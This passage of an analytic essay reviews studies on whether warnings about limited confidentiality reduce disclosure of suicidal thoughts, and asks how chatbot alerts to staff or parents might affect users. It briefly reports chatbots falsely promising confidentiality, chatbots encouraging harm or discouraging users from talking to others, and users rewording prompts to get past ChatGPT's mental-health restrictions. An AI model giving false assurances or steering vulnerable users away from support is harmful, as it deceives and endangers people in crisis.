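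Even that estimate depends on the study's design. Anestis and Green gave every soldier the questionnaires in the same order, so tiredness or second thoughts could account for part of the difference. The questionnaires were similar but not identical, and one may have picked up milder thoughts than the other. Because every soldier completed both, the difference in confidentiality was also unusually obvious. A soldier who knows that one form is safe can report suicidal thoughts there and leave them off the other. Someone who receives a single warning has no such choice and might respond differently.

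The study began with the concern that reporting suicidal thoughts can hold back a military career. Civilians mostly don't run that risk when they talk to a chatbot, so the 36% may be too high for them. But the soldiers faced only a possible referral to a professional, and a teenager may dread a message to her parents more than the soldiers dreaded a referral.

### Named and anonymous answers

Other researchers have compared answers people gave under their names with answers they gave anonymously. Anonymity removes every possible consequence of disclosure, including treatment, an entry in the record and embarrassment, so these studies probably overstate how much a notice about the limits of confidentiality would, by itself, reduce disclosure.

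The largest difference comes from an American infantry brigade. In 2008, its 3,502 soldiers went through the army's routine health screening after deployment, and researchers invited 2,500 of them to complete an anonymous survey with some of the same questions. The 1,712 who took part reported depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), suicidal ideation and interest in receiving care at two to four times the rates on the routine form. Many soldiers who wanted help seem not to have asked for it on the routine form, even though that form could have led to care.

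Nearly a third of the invited soldiers did not take part in the anonymous survey. If soldiers with problems were more likely to take part, the true difference between the survey and the routine form was smaller than it appeared. Only 20.3% of soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the routine form, which also suggests that this discomfort does not fully explain the difference.

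In *Evidence of under-reporting of behavioral health problems by high-risk individuals*, Leslie, Kelley and colleagues (2011) compared individual soldiers' answers on an anonymous survey with their screening results. They surveyed 6,714 service members and linked 2,217 of the surveys to screening results with the names removed. In the survey, 39% said that since coming home they had struggled with their emotions, stress, drinking or family life, or that people close to them had urged them to get help. Of these, 43% had reported no such problem at the screening.

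That amounts to about 17% of all respondents, not far above the 10–14% who admitted to underreporting. Some of the rest may have disagreed with their families. The study did not examine suicidal thoughts separately, but it found that the interview after the form rarely made up for what soldiers had left out. Health care providers recorded one-fifth as many major concerns about soldiers who had disclosed nothing on the form as about those who had disclosed a problem.

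British research suggests that asking for people's names can affect what they report, even when their answers carry no consequences. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, surveyed 611 troops in Iraq in early 2009. They alternated between handing out an anonymous questionnaire and one that asked for a name, date of birth, service number and addresses. They told all the troops that individual answers would not be reported to commanders or lead to a referral for care. Alternating is weaker than random assignment, but the two groups were similar in most respects.

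Probable PTSD appeared in 4.8% of the anonymous questionnaires (15 people) and 1.7% of the named ones (5 people). Symptoms of common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, were also more frequent in the anonymous questionnaires (22.9% compared with 18.1%), but this difference could have been due to chance. The survey did not measure suicidal thoughts.

Both groups were promised that nothing would follow from their answers, so fear of treatment probably doesn't explain the difference in reported PTSD, unless the troops doubted the promise. Their other answers suggest pride or shame. Of those who gave their names, 34.2% agreed that getting help would make them look weak, compared with 46.6% of the anonymous group. But the two groups were almost equally likely to agree that it would affect their career (41.1% and 41.8%). Some of what researchers attribute to fear of consequences may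 therefore be people's reluctance to look weak on a form with their name on it.

### Telling an interviewer and telling a sealed envelope

Deming, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Inconsistencies in Self-Reports of Suicidal Ideation and Attempts Across Assessment Methods*, asked 72 adults and, separately, 169 veterans from the Boston area about suicide several times under different conditions. In a phone interview to screen for eligibility, the interviewer explained the limits of confidentiality and took the caller's name, address and phone number. Participants later answered an interviewer and a questionnaire in the laboratory, then completed a confidential exit survey and sealed it in an envelope. The researchers promised never to link the survey answers to a name, and did not use them to assess anyone's risk.

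Among participants who had said on the phone that they had never thought of killing themselves, 5.4% in the community sample and 11.7% in the veteran sample reported in the laboratory interview that they had. In the exit survey, the figures were 16.7% and 23.7%. The increase between the interview and the exit survey is more informative than the first increase, because everyone in this group had said no on the phone and the figures could only go up. However, one version of the exit survey asked about "at least one thought" in a person's entire lifetime, which may have led people to count thoughts they had dismissed earlier.

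Answers about suicide attempts are less ambiguous. Of 123 veterans who denied an attempt in the laboratory interview, 11 reported one in the exit survey, while only one of the 37 who had told the interviewer about an attempt later denied it. Random mistakes would not normally be so one-sided, so some veterans were probably holding back from the interviewer.

In the community sample, by contrast, 22.9% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts on the phone also mentioned an attempt during that call. In the laboratory interview, 40.0% reported an attempt, and the same people reported one in the exit survey. Some people therefore told an interviewer face to face about an attempt they had not mentioned on the phone, so they did not need anonymity to disclose it. The conversation itself, or the few days between the call and the interview, may have led them to do so.

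Few participants admitted to answering inaccurately on purpose, and none of them had reported suicidal thoughts inconsistently. Deming and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that deliberate inaccuracy explained the inconsistent reports. But they had asked about participants' answers on the questionnaires, not in the phone call or the interview, where people had more reason to hide something.

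Some soldiers may not report suicidal thoughts under any conditions. Anestis, Mohn and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Potential Underreporting of Suicide Ideation Among U.S. Military Personnel*, used factors such as hopelessness to predict which of 497 military personnel had suicidal thoughts. Their model predicted such thoughts in about 10% of those who reported none. MSRC suggests that these people may be denying thoughts they have. But any such model also misclassifies some people who are telling the truth, so the 10% figure is not a count of people who conceal suicidal thoughts. The data come from the same research project as the comparison of two questionnaires, so they can't independently confirm it.

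### What people say they would disclose

Researchers can test warnings with less risk by asking people what they would disclose rather than what they are thinking. In a randomised trial in California published in 1997, adolescents were more willing to communicate with physicians who assured them of confidentiality, and to seek health care from them. The investigators hoped to find a way to explain the legal and ethical limits of confidentiality, but worried that doing so could make adolescents less likely to seek care in future, even for problems that no physician would report. If they were right, a warning about suicidal thoughts could also discourage people from raising subjects it doesn't cover.

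A more recent experiment, reported in 2024, found that an explanation can have the opposite effect. Researchers recruited 133 US veterans through social media groups for combat veterans and randomly assigned them to watch one of three versions of a simulated consent procedure. One was the usual procedure, and the other two added information meant to give patients a more realistic idea of what happens when they disclose suicidal thoughts. Veterans who saw either longer version were less hesitant to disclose such thoughts and trusted the simulated clinician more.

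The explanation was meant to correct exaggerated fears, such as those of therapy clients who expect to be hospitalised for any mention of suicide. The result suggests that explaining the rules accurately can reassure people who expected worse.

*A Matter of Trust*, a 2024 paper on confidentiality in the treatment of minors, reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make adolescents more willing to disclose sensitive matters to mental health professionals. Most adolescents have apparently never had such a conversation with their provider. But a conversation that mainly assures a teenager of privacy is quite different from a warning that suicidal thoughts are an exception, so a benefit from that reassurance doesn't show that the warning would also increase disclosure.

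All these results measure how willing people say they are to disclose. A veteran watching a video risks nothing by saying he would be open with the clinician on the screen, but a suicidal veteran could lose a good deal by being open in a real consulting room. The experiments can therefore show which explanations people find reassuring, but not how many people would go on to disclose.

### How much depends on the consequence

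The studies of people's actual answers differ most clearly in what consequences people could expect and whether they could avoid them by denying a problem.

| Who answered | What could follow | Avoidable by denial? | Reports compared with the safer condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents in the prevention trial | A breach of confidentiality | Yes | Significantly fewer reports of suicidal thoughts |
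| Adolescents in the emergency department | A 20-minute session with staff | Apparently not | No average difference in suicidal thoughts |
| National Guard soldiers | Referral to military professionals | Yes | About 36% fewer reports of suicidal thoughts |
| Soldiers in the American brigade | The army's routine follow-up | Yes | 50–75% fewer reports of each problem, including suicidal thoughts |
| British troops in Iraq | Nothing, but their name was on the form | Nothing to avoid | About 65% fewer cases of probable PTSD; no clear difference in common mental disorders |

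Reports of suicidal thoughts fell wherever denying them could spare people a consequence they might not want. This pattern is plausible, but it was noticed afterwards in a handful of studies that also differ in age, setting and method. None of them varied only the consequence, for example by telling some people that a clinician would hear of their answer and others that a relative would. We can infer that consequences matter, but not which ones matter most.

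The size of the effect is also uncertain. The National Guard study gives the most useful figure, because it measured current suicidal thoughts and gave the same soldiers both questionnaires. The 50–75% figure from the American brigade is better read as an upper limit, since it compares routine screening with complete anonymity. The emergency department trial shows that announcing a response does not always reduce reports.

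These comparisons also don't show who withholds suicidal thoughts. Losing a third of disclosures would matter less if they came mainly from people with fleeting thoughts than if they came from people with a plan. The National Guard figures show only whether soldiers reported suicidal thoughts, not how severe they were. The emergency department trial compared average scores, which could hide a drop in disclosure among the few adolescents in most danger.

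### Would chatbot users react in the same way?

The soldiers and adolescents in these studies were asked about suicidal thoughts, so those who wanted to hide them had to deny them or leave the question blank. Chatbot users usually bring up the subject themselves, so they can hide such thoughts by talking about something else. This takes less effort than concealment on a form. It is also harder to measure, because researchers can count how many people tick no, but a chatbot company has no record of what users decide not to type.

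Even in questionnaires, people often leave things out without saying so. In a 2023 survey of 17,729 secondary-school students, 46% had at least one concern about privacy, confidentiality or the use of their data, and 29% of those (about 13% of all the students) said this had made their answers less accurate. These students were also more likely than others to skip the questions about mental illness and mistreatment. A company that looked only at explicit mentions of suicide would miss similar withholding among its users, or might take it as a sign that they were doing better.

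Participants in these studies usually learned the confidentiality rules shortly before they answered, so a notice that a teenager read months earlier, when linking an account, would probably have a weaker effect. None of the studies tested a warning shown after a disclosure, which may stop a person from saying more.

The adolescents in the prevention trial were also given a definite rule: their consent form stated that a report of suicidal thoughts would end confidentiality. The thresholds for chatbot alerts are vague, and in Common Sense Media's tests the alerts often failed to arrive. Some users might disclose suicidal thoughts because an alert seems unlikely, while others might hold back because they can't tell what would trigger one.

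*Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a 2026 study of young adults, describes that second reaction to human professionals. Some participants hid suicidal thoughts from the professional they were seeing because they were unsure of the rules. One student studying away from her home state wasn't sure which reporting laws applied there, and hesitated to be honest with her counsellor "because I don't know what she'll do if I tell her". A clear notice might help someone in that position.

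If part of the reluctance in these studies comes from not wanting to look weak in front of others, as the British results suggest, people may start out more open with a chatbot than with an interviewer, even though the chatbot isn't anonymous. A notice that staff may read the conversation would then both warn of a possible consequence and add a human reader to what had felt like a private exchange. This could reduce disclosure more than in the studies, where people mostly knew from the start that someone would read their answers. The reduction could also be smaller, because a reviewer whom the user will never meet may be less embarrassing than an officer or a therapist. The 36% from the National Guard is therefore a reason to expect some loss of disclosures among chatbot users, but it can't be used to predict how large that loss would be.

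## Do people confide in chatbots because they expect no one to act?

A notice that a chatbot may alert someone would stop users from confiding in it only if they confide because they believe nobody will hear them or act. People who say they can talk to a chatbot because it is "only a computer" may mean that nobody will judge them, that nobody will have to worry about them, or that nobody will call a parent, a doctor or the police. Others may confide in chatbots because they are cheap and available at any hour, and a notice would give these users no reason to stop confiding.

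### Interviews with a virtual human

In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported an experiment on whether people open up more when they think no human is listening. According to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, 239 adults came to a laboratory for a simulated intake appointment, where a clinic questions new patients. A virtual human, an animated character on a screen, interviewed them. The researchers told half the participants that a computer alone ran the character, and led the other half to believe a person was controlling it.

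Pacific Standard reported in *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* that participants who thought they were talking only to a computer were more honest and open, with "significantly lower fear of self-disclosure". USC Today, the university's news site, adds that they were more honest about their symptoms, no matter how embarrassing. Lucas's team attributed the difference to "the sense that no one is observing or judging". Hatmaker writes that people are "far more likely" to confide in a virtual human than in a real one, which overstates the finding because both groups talked to a virtual human and a statistically significant difference isn't necessarily large.

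The experiment changed what people believed about who was listening, much as a notice about human review would. But the appointment was simulated, so neither group had much reason to expect a hospital admission or a call to relatives. The thought of a human observer apparently held people back, as it may have held back the British troops who reported less PTSD when they gave their names.

The interviewer's manner may matter too. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues suggest in *It's Only a Computer* that patients may disclose more to virtual humans designed to be supportive and "safe" to talk to. A company can give its chatbot that manner and still tell users that staff may read the conversation.

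The result from these interviewers is hard to apply to today's chatbots. The participants in 2014 had a single interview in a laboratory, whereas people may return to ChatGPT or Gemini for months, often from an account that holds their earlier chats. In the experiment, "only a computer" also meant that nobody else was in the conversation, but a user who knows she is talking to a machine may now wrongly assume that no human will learn what she said.

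### A chatbot that promises to forget

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, used a current language model to test a different reassurance, that the chatbot would forget the conversation. They recruited 127 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had each chat with it twice, about 24 hours apart. For 63 of them, the opening message described the chatbot as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation. For the other 64, the message described it as a companion that would remember what they shared and get to know them, and on the second day they saw the previous day's chat above the new one.

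The two sessions came in random order, one about loneliness and broken relationships and the other about books, sport, music and cooking. When the loneliness session came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger (5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7) than to the companion (5.2). When they had talked about hobbies the day before, the two groups were about equally comfortable (6.0 and 5.9), and those with the companion enjoyed the conversation more.

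Feeling comfortable did not clearly lead people to disclose more. Participants rated their honesty at 6.6 with the stranger and 6.5 with the companion. Both ratings were so near the top of the scale that a difference would have been hard to detect. Participants wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, but this difference could have been due to chance. Some people who talked to the companion said they had kept their answers about relationships vague or left out names.

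Participants who believed more strongly that chatbots can be intelligent felt closer to their chatbot but wrote less, by about seven words for each point on the scale. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that some people talk freely to a machine because they have a low opinion of it.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the promise to forget, because the stranger also had a different persona and showed no earlier chat. The conversations lasted about three minutes, none of the questions was about suicide, and nobody was going to act on the answers. Despite the promise, Cox and colleagues logged every message, including those to the stranger, to fix technical faults and count words, though they did not read them. A company may keep a record of a conversation that its chatbot forgets, and users in distress may not realize this.

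### Why people with recent mental health problems use AI

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, studied people much more like those alerts are meant to protect. They first read 230 Reddit posts closely to learn how people in distress describe their use of AI. They used the posts to develop a questionnaire, which 202 American adults completed through Prolific. All the respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support and experienced a mental health problem in the past year.

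About half of participants (51.5%) had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year, and 37.1% had had active thoughts of killing themselves. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Their average age was 38, so the results are weak evidence about teenagers.

Participants could tick several reasons for using AI for emotional support. The table lists seven of those reasons. The right-hand column is an inference, because Varadarajan and colleagues did not ask about alerts or human review.

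| Reason for using AI | Share of participants | How escalation might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% | An alert would worry whoever received it |
| Expected judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% | A reviewer or relative might judge them |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% | There may be nobody suitable to alert |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% | No direct effect |
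| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% | No direct effect |
| Did not think the problem serious enough for professional help | 27.7% | An alert might seem out of proportion |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% | They might fear the same from an alert |

The 21.3% falls between two of Blanchard's figures. Among clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist, 73% feared practical consequences, compared with 14% of those who had hidden other things. A figure in between is about what one would expect from Varadarajan and colleagues' mixed group, because they asked why people had used AI for emotional support of any kind, and almost half of their participants had not been suicidal in the past year.

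Some participants had specific fears. One, who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after him. Blanchard's client who feared losing her child to foster care was in a similar position.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants for their single most important reason. Of the participants, 49.0% chose an interpersonal reason, such as not wanting to be a burden, 18.8% chose the cost or availability of care, and 5.9% chose distrust of the mental health system or fear of telling a professional. The questionnaire offered four interpersonal reasons and only two of each other kind, which inflates the first figure. On average, about 12% of participants chose each interpersonal reason, about 9% chose each reason to do with access, and about 3% chose each reason to do with distrust or fear. The paper emphasizes interpersonal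 reasons over access to care, but the difference between them is smaller than the totals suggest. By either measure, few people gave distrust or fear as their main reason.

Alerts might still bother many people. Someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid burdening her sister would find that the company had told her sister. She might find that worse than being referred to a stranger whose job is to listen, even though a relative can do her less practical harm. Far more participants gave not wanting to be a burden as a reason than said they had nobody they trusted, so many were probably keeping their distress from people who would have listened.

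### What should a chatbot do when someone is suicidal?

Varadarajan and colleagues then asked participants to imagine that someone tells a chatbot they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Participants ranked six possible responses from most to least appropriate. Three of these offer resources or hand the person over:

- show standard crisis resources at once, before continuing
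- acknowledge what the person has said, then show standard crisis resources
- connect the person to a human immediately

The other three put the conversation first:

- ask a few questions about safety and circumstances, then suggest resources or next steps to match
- ask what kind of help the person wants and keep talking while offering options
- carry on, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear

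The response participants ranked highest was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources. Many had strong views about connecting the person to a human immediately, but they were almost evenly divided, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last. If participants had ranked the responses at random, about 17% would have put it in each of those places.

Varadarajan and colleagues reduced each ranking to one number. They took the mean rank of the three responses that put the conversation first and subtracted the mean rank of the three that offer resources or a handoff. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score means that the participant prefers resources or a handoff. A participant who ranked the three resource or handoff responses highest would score 5 − 2 = +3, and one who ranked them lowest would score −3.

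The score averaged +1.30 among participants with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more risk markers. Since the two mean ranks add up to 7, a score of +1.30 means resources and handoffs had an average rank of 2.85 and the other responses 4.15. At +0.07, the averages were almost the same (3.47 and 3.54).

Varadarajan and colleagues describe this as a declining preference for crisis escalation, which is a stronger claim than their score supports. Only one of the three responses on the escalation side brings in another person, and the other two just show helplines. The score could have fallen because people who have been suicidal have already seen the helpline numbers and found them of little use. An average close to zero also means that the group at highest risk had no overall preference, not that they opposed a handoff, and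 some of them may have badly wanted one.

The six ranked responses also did not include a message to a relative or a review by staff, which are the responses OpenAI and Meta have introduced. When a chatbot connects someone to a counsellor, that person knows about it and takes part in the conversation, whereas a parental alert starts a conversation between other people. Participants also judged what would be appropriate for "someone", and did not say what they would want for themselves or whether they would still disclose suicidal thoughts if they knew what the chatbot would do. Still, the finding is a warning to companies that test their crisis responses on the general public, because people who have never been suicidal may approve of a response that suits suicidal users less well.

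### Confidentiality, and honesty about its limits

Participants rated the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot that gives emotional support. Transparency about the limits of privacy ranked second, averaging 4.34 out of 5, behind honesty about uncertainty and limitations (4.46). Noticing when the user is in a crisis averaged 4.16, and emotional warmth ranked last at 3.99.

Many of them also wanted confidentiality. Almost half (47.5%) recalled a chatbot promising it at least once in the past year. Of the 93 who judged this behaviour, 69.9% said that a chatbot should make such promises and 12.9% said that it should not. People can consistently want a private conversation and want to know if it isn't private. A provider whose staff may read flagged chats can tell users so, but it can't offer them a private conversation.

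These reports rely on memory, and some participants may have mistaken a reassuring tone for a promise. But if the promises were as common as the figure suggests, some users believe that nobody will act because a chatbot told them so. ChatGPT's false assurances in BrightCanary's informal test show how such a belief could arise. An accurate notice would then contradict what the chatbot had told the user, who might feel deceived.

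The high rating for transparency is a good reason to tell people the limits of their privacy, out of respect for them, but it is much weaker evidence about what they will disclose. Like one of Blanchard's clients, a person may want to know those limits to decide what to keep to herself.

### People who turned to AI in a crisis

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates and collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis. They recruited the adults in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. OpenAI did not launch its parental alerts until that September, so the respondents' wariness of other people can't have been a reaction to those alerts.

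Among the respondents, 33% had turned to AI because they feared human judgement, 32% because they could not reach a professional or a friend at the time, and 26% because they did not want to be a burden. Some had a therapist but could not reach them when they needed help. Others had fallen out with the people they usually turned to. One respondent, whose distress concerned being LGBTQ+, was not out to family or friends and lived in a homophobic area. Even without a transcript, an alert to a relative could start the conversation this person was trying to avoid.

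Respondents to Ajmani and colleagues' survey were especially reluctant to use helplines. More than half had never tried one in a crisis, and of the 25 who had, only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. The researchers conclude that respondents were "overwhelmingly wary" of the human help available to them.

The respondents' later behavior suggests a milder explanation. After talking to the chatbot, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. More than a third of these wary people therefore talked to a human soon afterwards, though they chose whom to tell and when. They may have been protecting that choice. An alert takes some of it away, even if the company sends it to someone the user would eventually have told.

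The survey provides limited evidence about suicidal users. Only four of the 53 respondents described having active suicidal ideation when they turned to AI. Most respondents (79%) were satisfied with the conversation they chose to describe, but people put off by a chatbot may have been less willing to spend 45 minutes writing about it.

### When crisis mode puts people off

Users may also hold back because of how a chatbot responds in the conversation, even if they don't expect it to alert anyone. They can learn about crisis mode without being told. Someone who mentions suicide and gets a block of helpline numbers can take that response into account next time.

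One of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling one. None of the respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had consistently recommended it. These responses show that people can find referrals alienating at the moment they are supposed to help, but the group was too small, and included too few actively suicidal people, to conclude that referrals are useless.

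The larger survey, by Varadarajan and colleagues, had more favourable results. Of its participants, 89.1% had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and 80.3% of those thought it should. (The paper's text gives 97.9%, but its table of participants' judgements has the lower figure.) People who had seen such suggestions more often were not clearly more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). The data are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction.

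Participants objected much more to generic or repetitive responses. Of those who had received them, 64% said a chatbot should not respond this way, and people who received them more often also reported worse outcomes, such as feeling more distressed or more alone. This may explain why most people approve of referrals while some find them infuriating. A helpline number may seem generic when the chatbot keeps repeating it instead of first responding to what the person said. If so, ending the conversation, as under Google's February 2026 policy for Gemini, is more likely to put people off than showing a number and continuing to talk.

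There is some evidence that users change what they type when a chatbot becomes more restrictive. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed 177 posts and 9,924 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, all written in the year after the chatbot's release in November 2022. Many users noticed that ChatGPT's answers on mental health had become more general, which they attributed to new restrictions by OpenAI. Some reworded or reframed their requests to get the kind of help they had received before, and told others how to do the same.

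The examples from Jung and colleagues are indirect evidence that people censor themselves to avoid crisis mode, because the users were seeking therapy-like support, not hiding suicidal thoughts. But the motive is similar. These users wanted to keep talking about their problems, had learned what made the chatbot less helpful, and adapted. A suicidal user who wants to keep a conversation going could leave out the suicidal thoughts, and the company would then neither learn of them nor alert anyone.

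### Would a notice silence the same people?

All this evidence is about people's preferences, feelings and stated reasons. To predict from it that people would confide less if notified that a chatbot may alert someone, we have to assume that they currently expect no one to act, that they would read and believe the notice, and that it would matter more to them than everything else they like about talking to a chatbot.

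The posts that Jung and colleagues collected cast doubt on the first assumption. One user said they never told their therapist everything, since the therapist might judge them or even report what they said, but they could be completely honest with ChatGPT. Another was reluctant to share sensitive thoughts with ChatGPT because therapists have to follow confidentiality rules and ChatGPT gave no such assurance. Users like the second already suspected that someone at the company could read their conversations, and some kept using ChatGPT but stayed vague about personal details. They were worried about privacy, and a notice that staff read only flagged conversations might reassure a few of them.

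Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that people want some features of therapy from AI while avoiding its procedures and reporting obligations. This could plausibly explain why one in five feared telling a professional. But only about a third of the participants who had seen a chatbot act like a human therapist wanted it to do so, and people can dislike that for many reasons. The questionnaire had no items on reporting obligations or on what participants thought the chatbot company would do with a disclosure.

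How many people a notice would silence depends on which reasons for confiding in AI it undermines. It would affect about 6% of Varadarajan and colleagues' sample if it silenced only people whose main reason for using AI was distrust of the system or fear of telling a professional, and 62% if it silenced everyone who was trying not to burden or worry another person. Neither figure is a forecast, because most people had several reasons, and a notice would not make a chatbot more expensive or harder to reach at night. The gap between the figures shows that stated reasons are a poor basis for predicting a notice's effect, and that the effect may depend on whether the alert goes to a professional or to someone the user loves.

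More would be at stake for people who have no other support. In the same survey, 16.3% of participants (about 33 people) said that AI was the only support they used for their mental health. Of these, 70% had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year, compared with 48% of the other participants, and 70% were not in care. If a notice about alerts led them to stop mentioning suicide, probably nobody else would hear of it. But because they have the fewest alternatives, they might keep disclosing despite the notice, and an alert could then be how someone else first learned of their distress. Confiding in a chatbot was not always good for people at risk, however. Two-thirds of participants with active suicidal thoughts in the past year reported that a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of those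 without such thoughts.

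## What changes when the person alerted is a parent?

A parent has more power over a teenager than a clinician or a friend does, and is often better placed to help. Parents find treatment, pay for it and drive their children to it, and they are usually at home at night. They can also take away a phone, forbid a friendship or punish. An adult who sets up Trusted Contact can choose someone who has nothing to do with the crisis, but an alert about a teenager may go to parents whose treatment of her led to her suicidal thoughts.

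The parent also receives the alert without a professional there to help. A therapist who learns of a teenager's suicidal thoughts can talk to her before deciding whether to involve her parents, and can be in the room when they find out. OpenAI and Meta send the parent a message with advice and leave the conversation to the family.

### Why teenagers in treatment hide suicidal thoughts

For *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (2021), Fox, Bettis and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental health treatment and had a history of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury without intent to die. They recruited through Instagram and did not require parents' consent, so teenagers who were hiding something at home could take part. Between 945 and 1,495 people answered each question. Of the respondents,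 98% had had suicidal thoughts and 55% had attempted suicide. Of those who gave personal details, 95% were female at birth and only 13% described themselves as heterosexual, so they are not typical of American teenagers.

Among those who had had suicidal thoughts, 78% had told someone. They told friends most often, psychiatrists more often than parents, and the doctor they saw for check-ups least often. However, *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, a study of adolescents in a psychiatric crisis unit, concludes that telling peers may be a less positive experience, and that adolescents in clinical settings may be more likely than others to have told their parents.

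Fox and colleagues also asked what had kept the teenagers from being honest with therapists and doctors. The most common reason with both was worry that the professional would tell their parents. With therapists, fear of hospitalisation came second and fear of worrying their parents third, ahead of shame. *Disclosure of Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Sexual and Gender Identities* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) is based on the same survey. It reports that 77% of sexual and gender minority teenagers and 69% of the others gave worry that their parents would be told as a reason for not telling a therapist.

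By comparison, few of the therapy clients in Blanchard's survey mentioned fearing that people they knew would find out, but they answered in their own words rather than choosing from a list. The teenagers' answers also suggest that many of the young Australians who worried about confidentiality in McGillivray's survey were thinking of their parents.

Blanchard suspected that his clients exaggerated the risk of hospitalisation. Teenagers have better grounds for expecting a therapist to tell their parents. Fox and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which psychologists who work with children considered it "somewhat ethical" to tell parents even when an adolescent had thought about suicide only once, several months earlier. The psychologists found telling parents more acceptable when the adolescent had such thoughts more often.

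Teenagers were more likely to have told a professional about suicidal thoughts if that professional had asked directly. The survey doesn't show which came first, and some therapists may have asked because the teenager had already said something. Even among those who had been asked, 17% to 36% had not told a mental health professional and 20% to 45% had not told a doctor, depending on whether the question was about self-injury, suicidal thoughts or attempts. About 60% had held back from a doctor because a parent was present. A teenager can talk to a chatbot without a parent in the room, which may be part of its appeal, but parental alerts take away some of that privacy.

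### After a therapist has told a parent

Many of these teenagers already knew what it was like for a parent to find out. Fox and colleagues asked whether a therapist had ever told a parent with the teenager's permission, told a parent without it, helped the teenager to tell or forced the teenager to tell. They report that 48% had been forced to tell a parent or had a therapist tell one without their permission. The group sizes in their analysis give a higher share, about two-thirds (520 of 778), probably because the 48% was calculated from a larger number of respondents.

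The 64 teenagers whose therapists had only ever told parents without their agreement were the most likely to say they had since hidden their thoughts or behaviour from a therapist or lied about them. They also rated themselves the least likely to tell a therapist in future. The 456 whose therapists had told parents both with and without their agreement reported more hiding and lying than the 103 whose therapists had never told a parent, but they expected to disclose about as much in future. Among the 155 whose therapists had only told parents with their agreement or help, most reported no effect on their relationships or symptoms, and many said they had become more open in therapy.

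The comparison between the groups is not a fair test of how the therapists' actions affected teenagers. Therapists probably act without a teenager's agreement more often when the danger is greater or the family gets on badly, and those teenagers might have become more guarded anyway. The question also asked only about hiding and lying that resulted from bad experiences with telling therapists, so teenagers with no such experience could hardly say yes. Still, some teenagers had both kinds of experience, which suggests that one unwelcome disclosure does not necessarily end a young person's willingness to talk.

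An alert from a chatbot company to a parent is closer to a therapist telling a parent without permission, since OpenAI's help page doesn't mention warning the teenager beforehand. But if a teenager understood the alerts when she linked her account, and had a real choice about linking it, she agreed to them in a way that the therapists' patients had not.

### Half of parents do not know

One reason to alert parents is that many don't know their child has had suicidal thoughts. *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents’ Suicidal Thoughts* (Jones, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) compared interviews with 5,137 adolescents aged 11 to 17 from the Philadelphia area with interviews with a parent or, in a few cases, another adult who knew them. Half of the parents whose children reported having thought about killing themselves were unaware of it. Among parents whose children reported recurrent thoughts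 of death, three-quarters were unaware.

Adolescents also denied having suicidal thoughts in 48% of the cases where a parent reported them. Dinh and Ross (2019), in *Parents often unaware of adolescents’ suicidal thoughts*, give the share of adolescents who reported such thoughts as 8.1%. Together, the figures imply that in every 1,000 families, the parent and the child both reported suicidal thoughts in about 41, only the child did in about 40, and only the parent did in about 38. Some of those 38 parents may have been mistaken, or may have remembered an episode that the child no longer counted. Others probably knew about something their child would not tell an interviewer, which would make them better informed than any system that relies on what a teenager discloses.

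Jones and colleagues asked about suicidal thoughts at any time in the child's life, so the study doesn't show how many parents miss a current crisis. Parents were more likely to know if the adolescent had been in psychiatric treatment or the family had a history of suicide, and mothers knew more often than fathers. *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* also found that many caregivers were unaware. In 5.0% of families, both the young person and the caregiver reported that the young person had thought about suicide, and in 8.3% only the young person did, so about six in ten caregivers of young people who reported suicidal thoughts did not know.

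Parents can arrange treatment, stay close by on a bad night or lock away dangerous things without the teenager asking for help, but only if they know about the suicidal thoughts. A chatbot can do none of this, so a teenager who confides in one that alerts nobody gets at most a sympathetic answer and a helpline number. This is a strong argument for alerts, even if they lead some teenagers to hide suicidal thoughts.

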